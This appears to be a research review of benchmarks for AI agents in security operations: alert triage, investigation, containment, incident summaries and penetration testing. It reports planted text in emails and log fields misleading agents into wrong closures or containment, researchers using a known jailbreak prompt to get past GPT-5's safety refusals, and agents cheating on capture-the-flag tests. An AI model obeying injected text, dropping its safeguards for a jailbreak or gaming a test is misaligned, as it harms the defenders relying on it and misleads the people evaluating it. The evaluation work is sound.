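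A two-day run produced 114 scored alerts. In 59 of them, the model could see at least one event from an attack. Google's Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 32.7 a day to 3.3, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite reduced them to 2.7, a drop of about 90% for each. But Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 attack alerts, and flash-lite closed 31. Gemini 4 also closed about 44 harmless alerts, so roughly one in three of its closures was wrong.

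Analysts can still catch an attack after a wrong closure if another of its alerts reaches them, so the study also counts the attacks for which a model closed every alert. The detection software had caught 39 of the 73 attacks in the run. Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of them, and flash-lite did so for 17. Letting Gemini 4 run its own searches reduced its count to nine but nearly tripled its false alarms, to 9.3 a day. In the study's adversarial tests, text that an attacker writes into logged fields can lead these models to close more attacks.

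The losses fell when a fixed rule limited what the model could close. In a revised system, the highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it was at least 90% confident. The system also had better detection software, which linked evidence across the accounts and machines that an attack touched, so one attack tended to raise several alerts. In three new runs the software caught 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. It closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

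Three further runs, generated after the design was final, were less favorable. Gemini 4 missed four of the 23 attacks whose outcome depended on it. Over all six runs it missed four of 48, compared with 12 of 39 for the version that could close any alert. The simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one of its size, so the number of wrong closures a SOC would see per day can't be estimated from these runs. The detection software caught 88% of attacks of the types its rules were written for and 17% of the rest, and the model could not catch attacks that never raised an alert.

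### Restricting what the agent can search

One response to bad searches is to give the agent a short list of good ones. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested this with four small models in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. The agent first sees a summary of network events around the alert. It then chooses up to four ready-made queries, such as one for the machines that set off the most alerts, and runs one text search over other logs. It may also write one query of its own. Separate calls to the model summarize the results and either classify the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or request one more round.

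The researchers ran each model 100 times on half an hour of logs from a web server under attack, and 100 times on a quiet half hour from the same server. They invented the triggering alert, which read only "Suspicious behaviour".

| | Malicious | Benign | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack logs, summary only | 0% | 34% | 66% |
| Attack logs, with queries | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| Quiet logs, summary only | 0% | 44% | 56% |
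| Quiet logs, with queries | 1% | 57% | 43% |

The baseline reached its verdict from the summary alone, so the figures compare looking at the logs with hardly looking at all. They can't show whether ready-made queries work better than a free investigation, because no model in the study investigated freely. They are also averages over the four models, which hide large differences. GPT-5-mini recognized the attack every time but called the quiet logs uncertain every time, so a SOC using it would have had to review every alert. The 800 runs with queries used two half-hour extracts, so they measure how consistent the models are on one attack, which was mainly password guessing and probing, and provide little evidence about other attacks.

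*CORTEX* (2025) comes closer to comparing fixed procedures with free investigation. Its alerts come from real company SOCs. One agent assigns each alert to one or more of seven workflows, such as the one for logins from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. Other agents run the checks for each workflow, and the alert goes to an analyst if any workflow finds a reason to escalate it. On the alerts that needed action, *CORTEX* reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.78, while a single agent that had the same tools but chose its own searches reached 0.66. *CORTEX* took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent.

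The published results leave out recall, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. An F1 of 0.78 is compatible with any recall from 64% to 100%. *CORTEX* reports that its false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but defines the rate in terms of wrong verdicts of "non-actionable", which, read literally, are missed attacks. The comparison also changes two things at once, because *CORTEX* has both several agents and fixed workflows.

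### Language models against simple classifiers

A SOC with a store of labeled alerts could train an ordinary classifier instead of using a language model. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. The researchers set up six virtual machines, attacked some of them with standard testing tools, and collected 178 alerts, 104 from attacks and 74 from harmless activity. They gave each alert separately to eight language models from 2024 and 2025, with a two-sentence instruction and no search tools.

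| Model | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 11% | 14% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 7% | 34% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 70% | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3 | 4% | 91% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 30% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 11% | 0.68 |

The support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that here weighs the words in an alert, had the highest F1. But F1 weights recall and precision equally, which does not suit triage. Five of the eight language models missed fewer attacks than the classifier, but they did so by flagging between a third and nine-tenths of the harmless alerts. The classifier could also have missed fewer attacks with a lower cutoff.

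The classifier also had an advantage because it learned from labeled alerts in the same dataset, while the language models had seen no labeled examples. It was scored by five-fold cross-validation, each time training on four-fifths of the alerts and testing on the rest. The attack alerts all came from one small laboratory, and many came from the same testing framework, so the words that identified one attack probably identified others.

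That advantage can disappear when a new kind of attack arrives. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Escalate or Close*, using web requests instead of alerts. They trained detectors on six of seven families of attack, then tested them on the seventh. One family was path traversal, which uses file paths to reach files outside a website's folder. ModernBERT, a text classifier, escalated nearly all of these requests when it had trained on the family. When it hadn't, it escalated 50% to 81% of them, depending on the training run, at a setting that also escalated 5% of harmless requests. It rated 37% to 60% of the unfamiliar attacks as less than 5% likely to be attacks, so a SOC that reviewed only doubtful closures would not have reviewed them.

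Jev and Clef, two commercial models that the researchers did not train on the data, escalated at least 97.6% of every family at the same setting. These results may overstate how well the models handle new attacks, because the attack collections are public and the models may have trained on them. Jev also escalated 37% of requests that copied the form of an attack but contained only ordinary values, so part of its success came from recognizing unusual requests.

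Training a language model on past alerts can create the same weakness. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a small model trained on ten simulated runs wrongly closed 11% of alerts from attack types in its training data and 36% of alerts from other types. A classifier trained on a SOC's own history is therefore a reasonable choice for sorting the alerts the SOC gets every week, but its confidence on a new type of attack is a poor guide to whether a person should check the alert.

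### Why the scores differ so widely

Each test involves a different task, even though all of them ask for a verdict on an alert.

| Test | Models | Source of the evidence | Share of attacks among the alerts | Attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, five designs | GPT-4.1 | The agent's own searches | 18% | 40–70% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | GPT-4.1 | The agent's own searches | 18% | 3% |
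| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, first run | Gemini 4 | Events chosen by a program | 57% | 36% |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Four small models | A short list of queries | 50% | 2% |
| Rieger and colleagues | Eight models from 2024–25 | The alert alone | 58% | 4–44% |

A benchmark that supplies the evidence measures how well the model judges it, while one that makes the agent find the evidence also counts failed searches, which a SOC would face as well. The choice of evidence can matter as much as the model. In one simulated run, Gemini 4 caught 37% of all attacks when its input came from a simple method of combining signals and 67% when it came from a better one, with 3.3 false alarms a day each time. A SOC that uses the same model without the benchmark's surrounding software has no reason to expect the same miss rate.

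The base rate has a large effect on precision and F1. If 2% of alerts were attacks and each system kept its error rates, precision would fall from 80% to 5% for GPT-4.5, from 90% to 12% for the support vector machine, and from 95% to 63% for AIDA. GPT-4.5 would escalate about 330 harmless alerts for every 19 attacks. In the Gloucestershire table, the support vector machine would still have the highest F1, but DeepSeek-R1 would rise from last place to second despite missing 44% of attacks, because it flagged the fewest harmless alerts. A miss rate does not change with the base rate in this way, so it transfers better from a benchmark to a SOC if the attacks are similar.

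Labels also limit the scores models can reach. ALERT-BENCH labels an alert as harmless if it matches no marked attack event. Three of its attack alerts have log lines that are identical to harmless ones apart from the time and a process number, and AIDA missed all three. Rieger and colleagues also asked models to rank alerts by priority, and used the severity level assigned by Wazuh as the correct answer. This made 136 of the 178 alerts low priority. Only 74 alerts were harmless, so the correct answer for at least 62 attack alerts was "low", and a model that ranked one of them higher lost a point. The best language model matched Wazuh on half the alerts, while answering "low" every time would have matched 76%.

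Sometimes the labels depend on facts missing from the model's input. To produce harmless alerts, Rieger and colleagues mistyped an administrator's password three times and ran a script with encoded commands that kept a user's screen from locking. An analyst could ask the administrator or the user. The model received only the failed logins and encoded commands, with nothing to show who was responsible, so calling them suspicious was sensible but scored as an error. The university analysts who recognized students' tunnels had the same kind of outside knowledge. In the simulated company, removing the table of device owners reduced the share of attacks that flash-lite kept in view from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving agents tools that look up account roles and approved maintenance, but did not test them.

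The model's age also matters, although newer models aren't always better. Rieger and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 missed 30% of attacks while the older GPT-4o missed 6%. GPT-4o also flagged more than twice as many harmless alerts, so the two models differ in how readily they call an alert an attack as well as in skill. Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA, but not the five simpler designs, on five open-weight models. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 matched GPT-4.1, missing four of 54 attacks. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS missed 21, and the older, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 missed 49. Gemma4 missed none but raised false alarms on 31 of 246 harmless alerts.

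The leading models of late 2026 do better on a related task. *Noise Bench*, a test by the vendor Edge Delta that was last updated in October 2026, gives a model a batch of alerts about service outages, along with the context an engineer would look up. The model must decide which alerts should wake someone, and it scores zero for the batch if it suppresses one serious incident. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.961 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.954. This test differs from security triage in that no attacker is trying to look normal and the testers had already found the evidence. Gemini 4, the most recent general-purpose model in the security tests above, lost 12 of 39 attacks at a low reasoning setting, so it might lose fewer at a higher one.

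## Tests on incident investigation and response

Once an analyst escalates an alert, someone has to work out how the attacker got in, what else they reached, how to stop the attack and what to tell the people affected. Unlike a triage verdict, which is either right or wrong, an investigation produces dozens of findings and can be mostly right while missing the most important one.

### Answering an investigator's questions

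*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tests the same models on triage and on investigation. Its benchmark, SIABENCH, has 135 alerts to triage and 25 attacks to investigate.

In the triage test, the agent receives an alert and a file of about 10,000 network packets. On a set of 100 alerts, half of them attacks, GPT-5 got 98 right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 96, and the small GPT-4o-mini got 75. GPT-5 missed two attacks and raised no false alarms, while Sonnet 4.5 caught every attack and raised four false alarms. A SOC would usually prefer Sonnet 4.5's result despite its lower accuracy. On another set of 35 alerts, five of them attacks, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 51.4% because it called 16 of the 30 harmless alerts attacks. All four models missed one of the five attacks.

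The 25 investigations come from websites that train junior analysts. Each includes a list of questions and evidence such as recorded network traffic, a copy of a computer's memory or a malicious file. There are 229 questions in all. The agent works at a command line, where it can run forensic tools and install others. Sonnet 4.5 did best, answering an average of 82% of the questions per investigation, but it answered every question in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 81% and answered every question in five investigations, and GPT-4o averaged 58% and did so in three.

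One early mistake can make an agent miss several questions. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer later questions about it. The researchers found that such dependencies were the most common cause of failure for the better models. The models did better on noisy activity than on hidden activity. Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered every question about scanning and other reconnaissance, but 74% of those about how the attacker avoided detection and 71% of those about how the attacker first got in.

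Newer models fail less often, but their failures are harder to notice. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% and answered 15% wrongly. An analyst can see when an agent has given up and take over, but a wrong answer looks like a correct one.

The list of questions also makes the task easier than a real investigation. The researchers reworded questions that gave too much away, so "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" became a question about whether any port scanning happened and, if so, from where. The new wording still prompts the agent to look for port scanning. In a SOC nobody supplies such a list, and an agent that doesn't look for stolen passwords will leave them out of its report.

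Solutions to these exercises are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The researchers renamed files and paraphrased descriptions, then tested three models on newer exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 60% of 68 new questions about network traffic and GPT-4o answered 37%, down from 69% and 51% on the benchmark's network tasks. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions from a later set. The researchers concluded that memorization had little influence because the models kept their ranking. The new exercises may have been harder, but the lower scores could also reflect some memorization of the original ones.

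### What the surrounding software adds

The same researchers removed parts of their agent's scaffolding, the program and instructions around the model, to see how much each part contributed.

| Part removed | Model | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time (all questions at once instead) | GPT-4o, network traffic | 51% | 30% |
| One question at a time (all questions at once instead) | GPT-5, network traffic | 88% | 75% |
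| Summaries of long tool output | GPT-5, memory | 76% | 65% |
| Summaries of long tool output | GPT-5, malware | 76% | 77% |
| Instruction to reason before acting | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, memory | 70% | 47% |

Without summaries, GPT-4o overran its input limit in 11 of the 25 investigations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven. GPT-5 accepts much longer input and never overran its limit, but summaries still helped it with memory copies and network traffic, which produce very long output. Instructing GPT-5 to reason first made no significant difference. A SOC that replaces its model should therefore test its scaffolding again, because some of it may no longer help.

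GPT-5 also needed a different kind of workaround because some tasks triggered its safety rules. The researchers completed those tasks with a known "jailbreak" prompt, which gets a model to ignore such rules. A SOC could face the same refusals during an incident.

Better scaffolding can raise scores substantially. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, advertised a talk on taking AI investigators from barely passing to over 96% on a set of cloud investigation exercises, starting from off-the-shelf tools. The methods included choosing a better model as well as adding a layer that explains the log data to the model, so the gain can't all be credited to scaffolding.

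### Following an attack through the logs

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, tested the narrower skill of tracing an attack through a company's logs. They staged eight attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, in Microsoft's cloud, and kept 57 tables of logs and alerts. The agent can write up to 25 database queries and has to discover for itself how the tables are laid out.

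The researchers linked alerts that share a detail such as a user, machine or address. Each question starts from one alert and asks about a detail attached to another, and the shortest chain of links between the two serves as a model solution. In one example, the agent had to find a user's ID and use it to look up the account's security identifier. The researchers used a language model to turn these chains into 7,542 questions and set aside 589 for testing.

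A correct answer scores 1. If the answer is wrong, the scorer gives partial credit for any intermediate findings it contains. The finding just before the answer earns 0.4, the one before that earns 0.16, and each earlier one earns 0.4 times as much as the one after it. An agent that reports both intermediate findings on a three-step chain but gets the final answer wrong scores 0.56. On a very long chain, an agent could score almost 0.67 without answering correctly.

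Because the benchmark gives partial credit, the average score can be higher than the share of questions answered correctly. In the version that Wu and colleagues presented in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 0.606, so it answered at most 61% of the questions correctly and possibly far fewer. GPT-5.1 scored 0.582, Sonnet 4.5 0.487 and GPT-4o 0.293. Microsoft (2025) had ranked GPT-5 first in October, at 56.2%. Opus 4.5 scored 0.83 on a business email fraud but 0.49 on an intrusion in which the attackers moved through the network by hand. Partial credit is reasonable when an analyst will continue from the agent's last correct finding, but it overstates the agent's value if the SOC acts on the final answer.

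In this test, detection tools had already identified much of what the model had to find. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, 0.213 with only raw logs, and 0.459 with only alerts. The questions and answers were drawn from the alerts, so an attacker's step that set off no alert could not be the answer to any question.

Wu and colleagues also let agents retry. Allowing three attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 0.354 to 0.563, whether or not the agent criticized its failed attempt before trying again. But the agent retried only after the scorer marked its answer wrong, and a SOC has no such scorer. In ALERT-BENCH, where agents reviewed their own verdicts without being told whether they were right, the reviews did more harm than good.

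### Intrusions that no alert revealed

A compromised machine usually contains more evidence of the attack than its alerts show. For *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked ten cloud machines over the network, then saved a snapshot of each disk. The agent being tested receives the snapshot, the alerts and the results of security scans. It writes reports on the intrusion and the machine's weaknesses, and a plan to repair the damage. Three language models grade the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

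Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 23 models, averaging 72.4% across finding problems and planning repairs. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines. The agents reliably found what the alerts pointed to but often didn't search the disk for anything else. On average, the models found 75% of the details the checkpoints required about the intrusion itself, such as malicious files, but 59% of those about persistence mechanisms, which are the changes an attacker makes to get back in.

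On one machine, the attacker guessed a password, installed a program that mines cryptocurrency, and hid commands in three places to restart it. An analyst who deletes the program but misses one of those commands will soon see it running again. If the attacker were quietly stealing data instead, there might be no such sign of a missed command.

Every model scored lower on repair plans than on findings, by as much as 34.7 points for GPT-5.5. Agents tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest. The researchers graded the written plans without carrying them out, so the scores don't reflect whether a repair would have failed or broken something else.

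*SIR-Bench* is designed to measure the same weakness. It uses 794 test cases, based on 129 patterns from anonymized real incidents, to separate agents that find new evidence from agents that only reword the alert. In *From Alert to Evidence*, a SANS paper on agents for forensic triage, Blackard (2026) similarly objects that many AI tools produce only a summary or a single set of observations when an investigation requires more. According to the review of newer tests in *DiagChain* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing attack chains, results also depend on how much data the agent has to search and how many steps it may take.

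In 2026 SANS ran a contest, Find Evil!, for agents that do forensic work and can prove what they found. It drew 291 submissions, and 90 practitioners logged 1,775 evaluations (SANS Institute, 2026). One judge quoted by SANS praised the entries for their emphasis on evidence, reproducibility and self-correction. SANS is adding the two winning agents to its free forensic toolkit. Readers can catch invented findings by opening the files that an agent cites, but this doesn't help them find evidence that the agent missed, such as a hidden command.

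### Containment

Few tests let an agent take containment actions and then count the wrong ones. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) does this in a simulation. An attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches data and tries to send it out. Meanwhile, the agent has 15 steps in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. The simulator scores the agent's actual actions, not the ones it claims in its report.

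Barnes ran four models on 40 scenarios each. His published rates work out to these counts:

| Model | Scenarios where it took a containment action | Scenarios with at least one wrong action | Wrong-action scenarios as a share of those where it acted | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |
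| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |

When the models acted, they always identified the real threat. But roughly three in ten of their actions were against the wrong machines, domains or users (about 0.43 wrong actions for every correct one). The agents had fetched trustworthy evidence about the target before between 38% and 54% of containment actions.

Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it took wrong actions in the fewest scenarios and waited longest before acting. Much of the difference comes from the 15 scenarios in which it contained nothing, although every scenario included an attack. When it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek to include a wrong action. The scoring awards a full point for a correct action, deducts half a point for a wrong one, and deducts nothing for leaving the attacker alone. DeepSeek earned the highest total score despite taking wrong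 actions in 26 scenarios.

These error rates would change the earlier calculation, in which having a person approve an account lock wasn't worth the $10 it cost. If 30% of the locks were wrong instead of 5%, with the other figures unchanged, approval would save $48. It would then be worth its $10 cost unless the wait let a real attacker do more than about $54 of damage.

The rates probably don't carry over directly to a real SOC. Barnes tested one type of attack in 40 scenarios, with no human analysts for comparison. The agent's instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged it to use them. A confidence threshold may prevent many wrong actions. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, where the model could isolate a machine or user only after reaching a confident verdict, about one in eight isolations was for harmless activity.

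Attackers can also cause wrong actions on purpose. Every OpenSec scenario contained text written to mislead the agent, for example in a phishing email that it had to read. An attack counted as successful if the agent used a name or address that appeared only in the planted text. Crude commands to ignore instructions rarely succeeded, but text that fitted the situation succeeded in 15% to 25% of scenarios. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker can make an automated defense cut off the company's own users without misleading the model, by triggering high-confidence detections.

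### Writing the summary

At the end of an investigation, an analyst summarizes it for managers, auditors and lawyers. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could write these summaries at Google. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, the investigation notes for 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023. The study involved 18 Google security analysts. In the first part, 15 of them read each incident's ticket and compared the model's summary with the original human one, without being told which was which.

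The analysts preferred the human summary 128 times and the model's 83 times. They noted missing details in 73 of the model's summaries (35%) and inaccuracies in 89 (42%). One summary left out the finding that nobody had used an exposed key, and another falsely stated that the team was working with the manufacturer. The model did worst on malware incidents, with missing details in 26 of 42 comparisons. Human summaries had gaps too, and analysts credited the model's summary with better coverage in 87 comparisons, but with better accuracy in only nine.

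The instructions may have caused some of the omissions. The response team told the model to write two or three sentences for a junior colleague and to avoid technical words, and analysts then criticized summaries for lacking technical details. The team also told the model to stick to facts, but it still invented information.

Joint drafting went better. Analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts, changing a median of 27% of the text. Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons and the human summary in 17, and rated the two about equal in the other 17. This comparison favors the edited drafts, because their editors were taking part in a study while the original authors were closing tickets during a working day. The participants also wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the study's conditions, which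 would have been a fairer baseline, but the judges didn't assess those. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance.

The error rates come from an old model, and a newer one would probably invent less. Later evidence on longer documents is mixed. In *SecRespond*, 2026 models still produced incomplete repair plans. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes an earlier test of threat reports, in which models from the GPT-4 generation sorted 488 articles adequately, but none drafted reports that analysts accepted on the difficult question of who was behind an attack.

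The analysts at Google worried more about wrong facts than about omissions, although their edits suggest that the two were equally common. They reported adding at least a moderate amount of detail to 32 of the 75 drafts and making at least a moderate number of factual corrections to 33. An analyst who worked on the incident may recognize a wrong fact or catch it by checking the ticket, but an omission leaves no statement to check. A lawyer who reads the summary without the ticket has no reason to suspect a missing detail, and may not notice a plausible invention either.

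Incident responders warn in an abstract for Blue Team Con (2026), a security conference, that an invented entry in the timeline could lead a company to repair damage that never happened, and that a missed path between machines could leave the attacker a way back in.

A reviewer can find omissions in a summary by comparing it with the ticket, which contains everything the investigators recorded. Evidence missing from an investigation is still on a disk or in a log that nobody opened, so a reviewer can't find it by reading the agent's report. The reviewer has to search independently, at least on a sample of cases, so the review cost is closer to the $40 in the earlier example than to the $2.

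One of Google's analysts said that writing summaries by hand forced the analyst to check that the investigation had answered every original question and followed every lead. A SOC that delegates the summary to an agent may lose this check.

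## Trials in penetration testing and vulnerability finding

A penetration tester's report lists weaknesses and the steps that revealed each one. The customer can repeat those steps, and a weakness that nobody can reproduce is probably a false alarm. Missed weaknesses are harder to find because they leave no record. When a triage agent misses an attack, the alert stays among the closed ones, where a reviewer might find it in a sample. Unlike triage with read-only tools, testing also requires the agent to act on live systems, so it can damage them or stray into systems that belong to someone else.

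### An agent against ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested people and agents on a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. The Stanford-led team paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses. Each professional had a student-level account and about ten hours of working time. The team also tested six existing agents and one of its own, ARTEMIS.

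In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, up to eight at a time in this trial. A triage module checks that each finding is in scope and new, then tries to reproduce it before submission. ARTEMIS periodically summarizes its progress, clears its input and resumes. This let it run for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten. Of the existing agents, two refused the task and one stalled early. Codex finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours.

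A participant's score is the sum, over all valid findings, of a severity weight W and a difficulty score. W is 8 for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. If D is the difficulty of detecting the weakness and E the difficulty of exploiting it, the difficulty score is

D + E if the tester exploited the weakness, or D − 0.2E if the tester only confirmed it.

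One critical weakness was a management server that still accepted its factory password. D and E were both 3, so it earned 14 points if exploited and 10.4 if only confirmed. Invalid reports earned no points but carried no penalty.

| Rank of 15 | Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
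| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| – | Average of the ten professionals | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 |

The better ARTEMIS configuration outscored nine of the ten professionals. It would also have ranked second on severity alone, so its rank doesn't depend on the unusual bonus for difficulty. But the agents raised far more false alarms. The professionals' 71 reports included one invalid report and one duplicate, while ARTEMIS's 22 included six invalid reports and one duplicate. Each configuration ran once, so chance could explain part of the gap between the configurations.

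ARTEMIS works by typing commands and handles graphical interfaces badly. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of Windows machines through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same product's settings and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful, because the server answered "OK" while sending it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen the login page. The triage module tries to reproduce findings, but this is weak protection against such errors, since a second agent reading the same reply may make the same mistake.

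Working without a browser helped ARTEMIS in one case. Six professionals found a weakness in a management server with a modern web page, but none found it in an older server whose encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to connect. Both ARTEMIS configurations found the weakness in the older server.

The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that professionals had found and it had missed. With the right hint it found each of them at least once, so it could exploit them but had failed to locate them on its own. It often reported a minor problem on the right machine and moved on to the next machine.

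The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that its defenses would normally have blocked, which made the trial easier than a real engagement. But testers had less time to follow up on early findings than in most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks.

### What the agent costs

The study's abstract compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 configuration, which came seventh and had barely half its reports accepted. The configuration that came second cost $59 an hour.

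Over ten hours, the GPT-5 version cost about $30 per valid finding and the better version about $66. The professionals, at $60 an hour, cost about $87 per valid finding. The agents' figures exclude the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents constantly, while someone from the IT department monitored the network. Paying one person $60 an hour to watch the agent would raise the cost per valid finding to about $130 for both versions, above the professionals' $87. If one person could watch three agents at once, the GPT-5 version would cost about $64 per valid finding.

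Checking the reports also costs money. If an engineer paid $60 an hour took an hour to dismiss each false report, the GPT-5 version's four false reports would add $40 to the cost of each valid finding, and the better version's two would add about $13.

The models in the trial date from 2025, and newer ones are better attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, reported in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on multi-step attack simulations. GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one from start to finish. But an agent can complete a simulated attack and still make false reports, so these results may not mean fewer false alarms for a customer.

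Comparisons between generations of agents often change several things at once. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older version of the agent PentestGPT, which runs Kimi K2.5 and has a person describe graphical screens to it, with a newer autonomous version that runs Claude Opus 4.8. Any difference in results could come from the model, the software or the loss of the human helper.

### Counting what everyone missed

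The ten professionals together found 49 different weaknesses. The best found 13, about a quarter of the total, and the average participant found about 14%. Most participants found the same two weaknesses, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. This suggests that more remained undiscovered, and the older management server is one example. A clean report from a single tester, human or machine, is therefore weak evidence that a network is secure.

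Comparing two independent searches is a standard way to estimate how many weaknesses were missed, but the estimate can be far too low. Judging by the titles and scores of their findings, one professional found 8 weaknesses, another found 7, and 3 appeared on both lists. That gives an estimated total of 8 × 7 / 3, or about 19, but the whole group found 49. The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, whereas the testers tended to find the same easy ones. Comparing an agent with a person who uses the same scanning tools would also underestimate the total.

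### Why capture-the-flag scores predict field results poorly

Most published tests of hacking agents use capture-the-flag exercises, where the agent has to retrieve hidden text, the flag, from a prepared system. Lin and colleagues ran ARTEMIS on one such set, Cybench. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the exercises and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the live network, also with GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent scored 19.4. CyAgent had solved more exercises with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, but it scored slightly higher on the network with Sonnet 4.

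In a capture-the-flag exercise, there is always a weakness to find, and a hidden string called a flag confirms when the agent has found it. On a live network, the agent has to choose among thousands of machines, judge whether a finding is real and decide when to stop. A wrong guess at a flag does no harm, but a false report wastes hours of someone's time. An agent can also get a flag in ways the designers did not intend. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability.

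Flags are still an easy way to measure a narrow skill, and they allow a fair comparison on identical tasks. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave four autonomous agents the same challenge descriptions and files as human teams. The researchers had already found that people's poor prompts and gaps in knowledge often limited what teams got from an AI assistant. A similar comparison on an open-ended test would be harder, because the testers may find different things.

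In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose a four-step protocol for scoring the findings themselves. Most of them work at Ethiack, a Portuguese security company.

1. Experts list every weakness they know of in a target.
2. A language model compares each of the agent's reports with the list and marks every entry it could match.
3. An algorithm pairs reports with entries so that each entry counts at most once. Two reports of the same flaw become one success and one duplicate, and a report that matches nothing counts as a false alarm.
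4. Experts periodically examine the unmatched reports, because some describe real weaknesses missing from the list. They add these and rescore the earlier runs.

The researchers compared the automatic matching with experts' verdicts on 50 reports, half of them false. The model they chose misclassified about one report on average.

They tested nine combinations of agent and model on three deliberately vulnerable applications with 108 listed weaknesses. One application came from a capture-the-flag benchmark and had a single flag but 20 weaknesses, so its original scoring would have ignored nearly everything a customer would want to know. Each agent received only a web address and an instruction to find and exploit everything. The four best combinations differed mainly in the kind of error they made:

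| Agent and model | Precision | Recall compared with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | – |
| PentAGI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2 points lower |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | 15 points lower |
| Strix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 19 points lower |

No combination found every weakness in a single run. An organization with one engineer to check reports might choose Strix, whose reports are nearly always right, although it misses more weaknesses than Claude Code. An organization that can easily check reports would do better with Claude Code.

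Running an agent several times is another way to find more weaknesses. If each run finds 30% of them, three runs would still total 30% if they all found the same ones, but about 66% if they were independent. Strix with Sonnet nearly doubled its recall over three runs, so the runs must have found substantially different weaknesses, and it stayed comparatively precise. PentAGI with the same model accumulated false alarms. Its F1 score still rose, but its F0.5 score, which gives precision more weight than recall, fell below its single-run average. Repeated runs of such an agent are therefore a poor choice for an organization where checking reports takes a lot of work.

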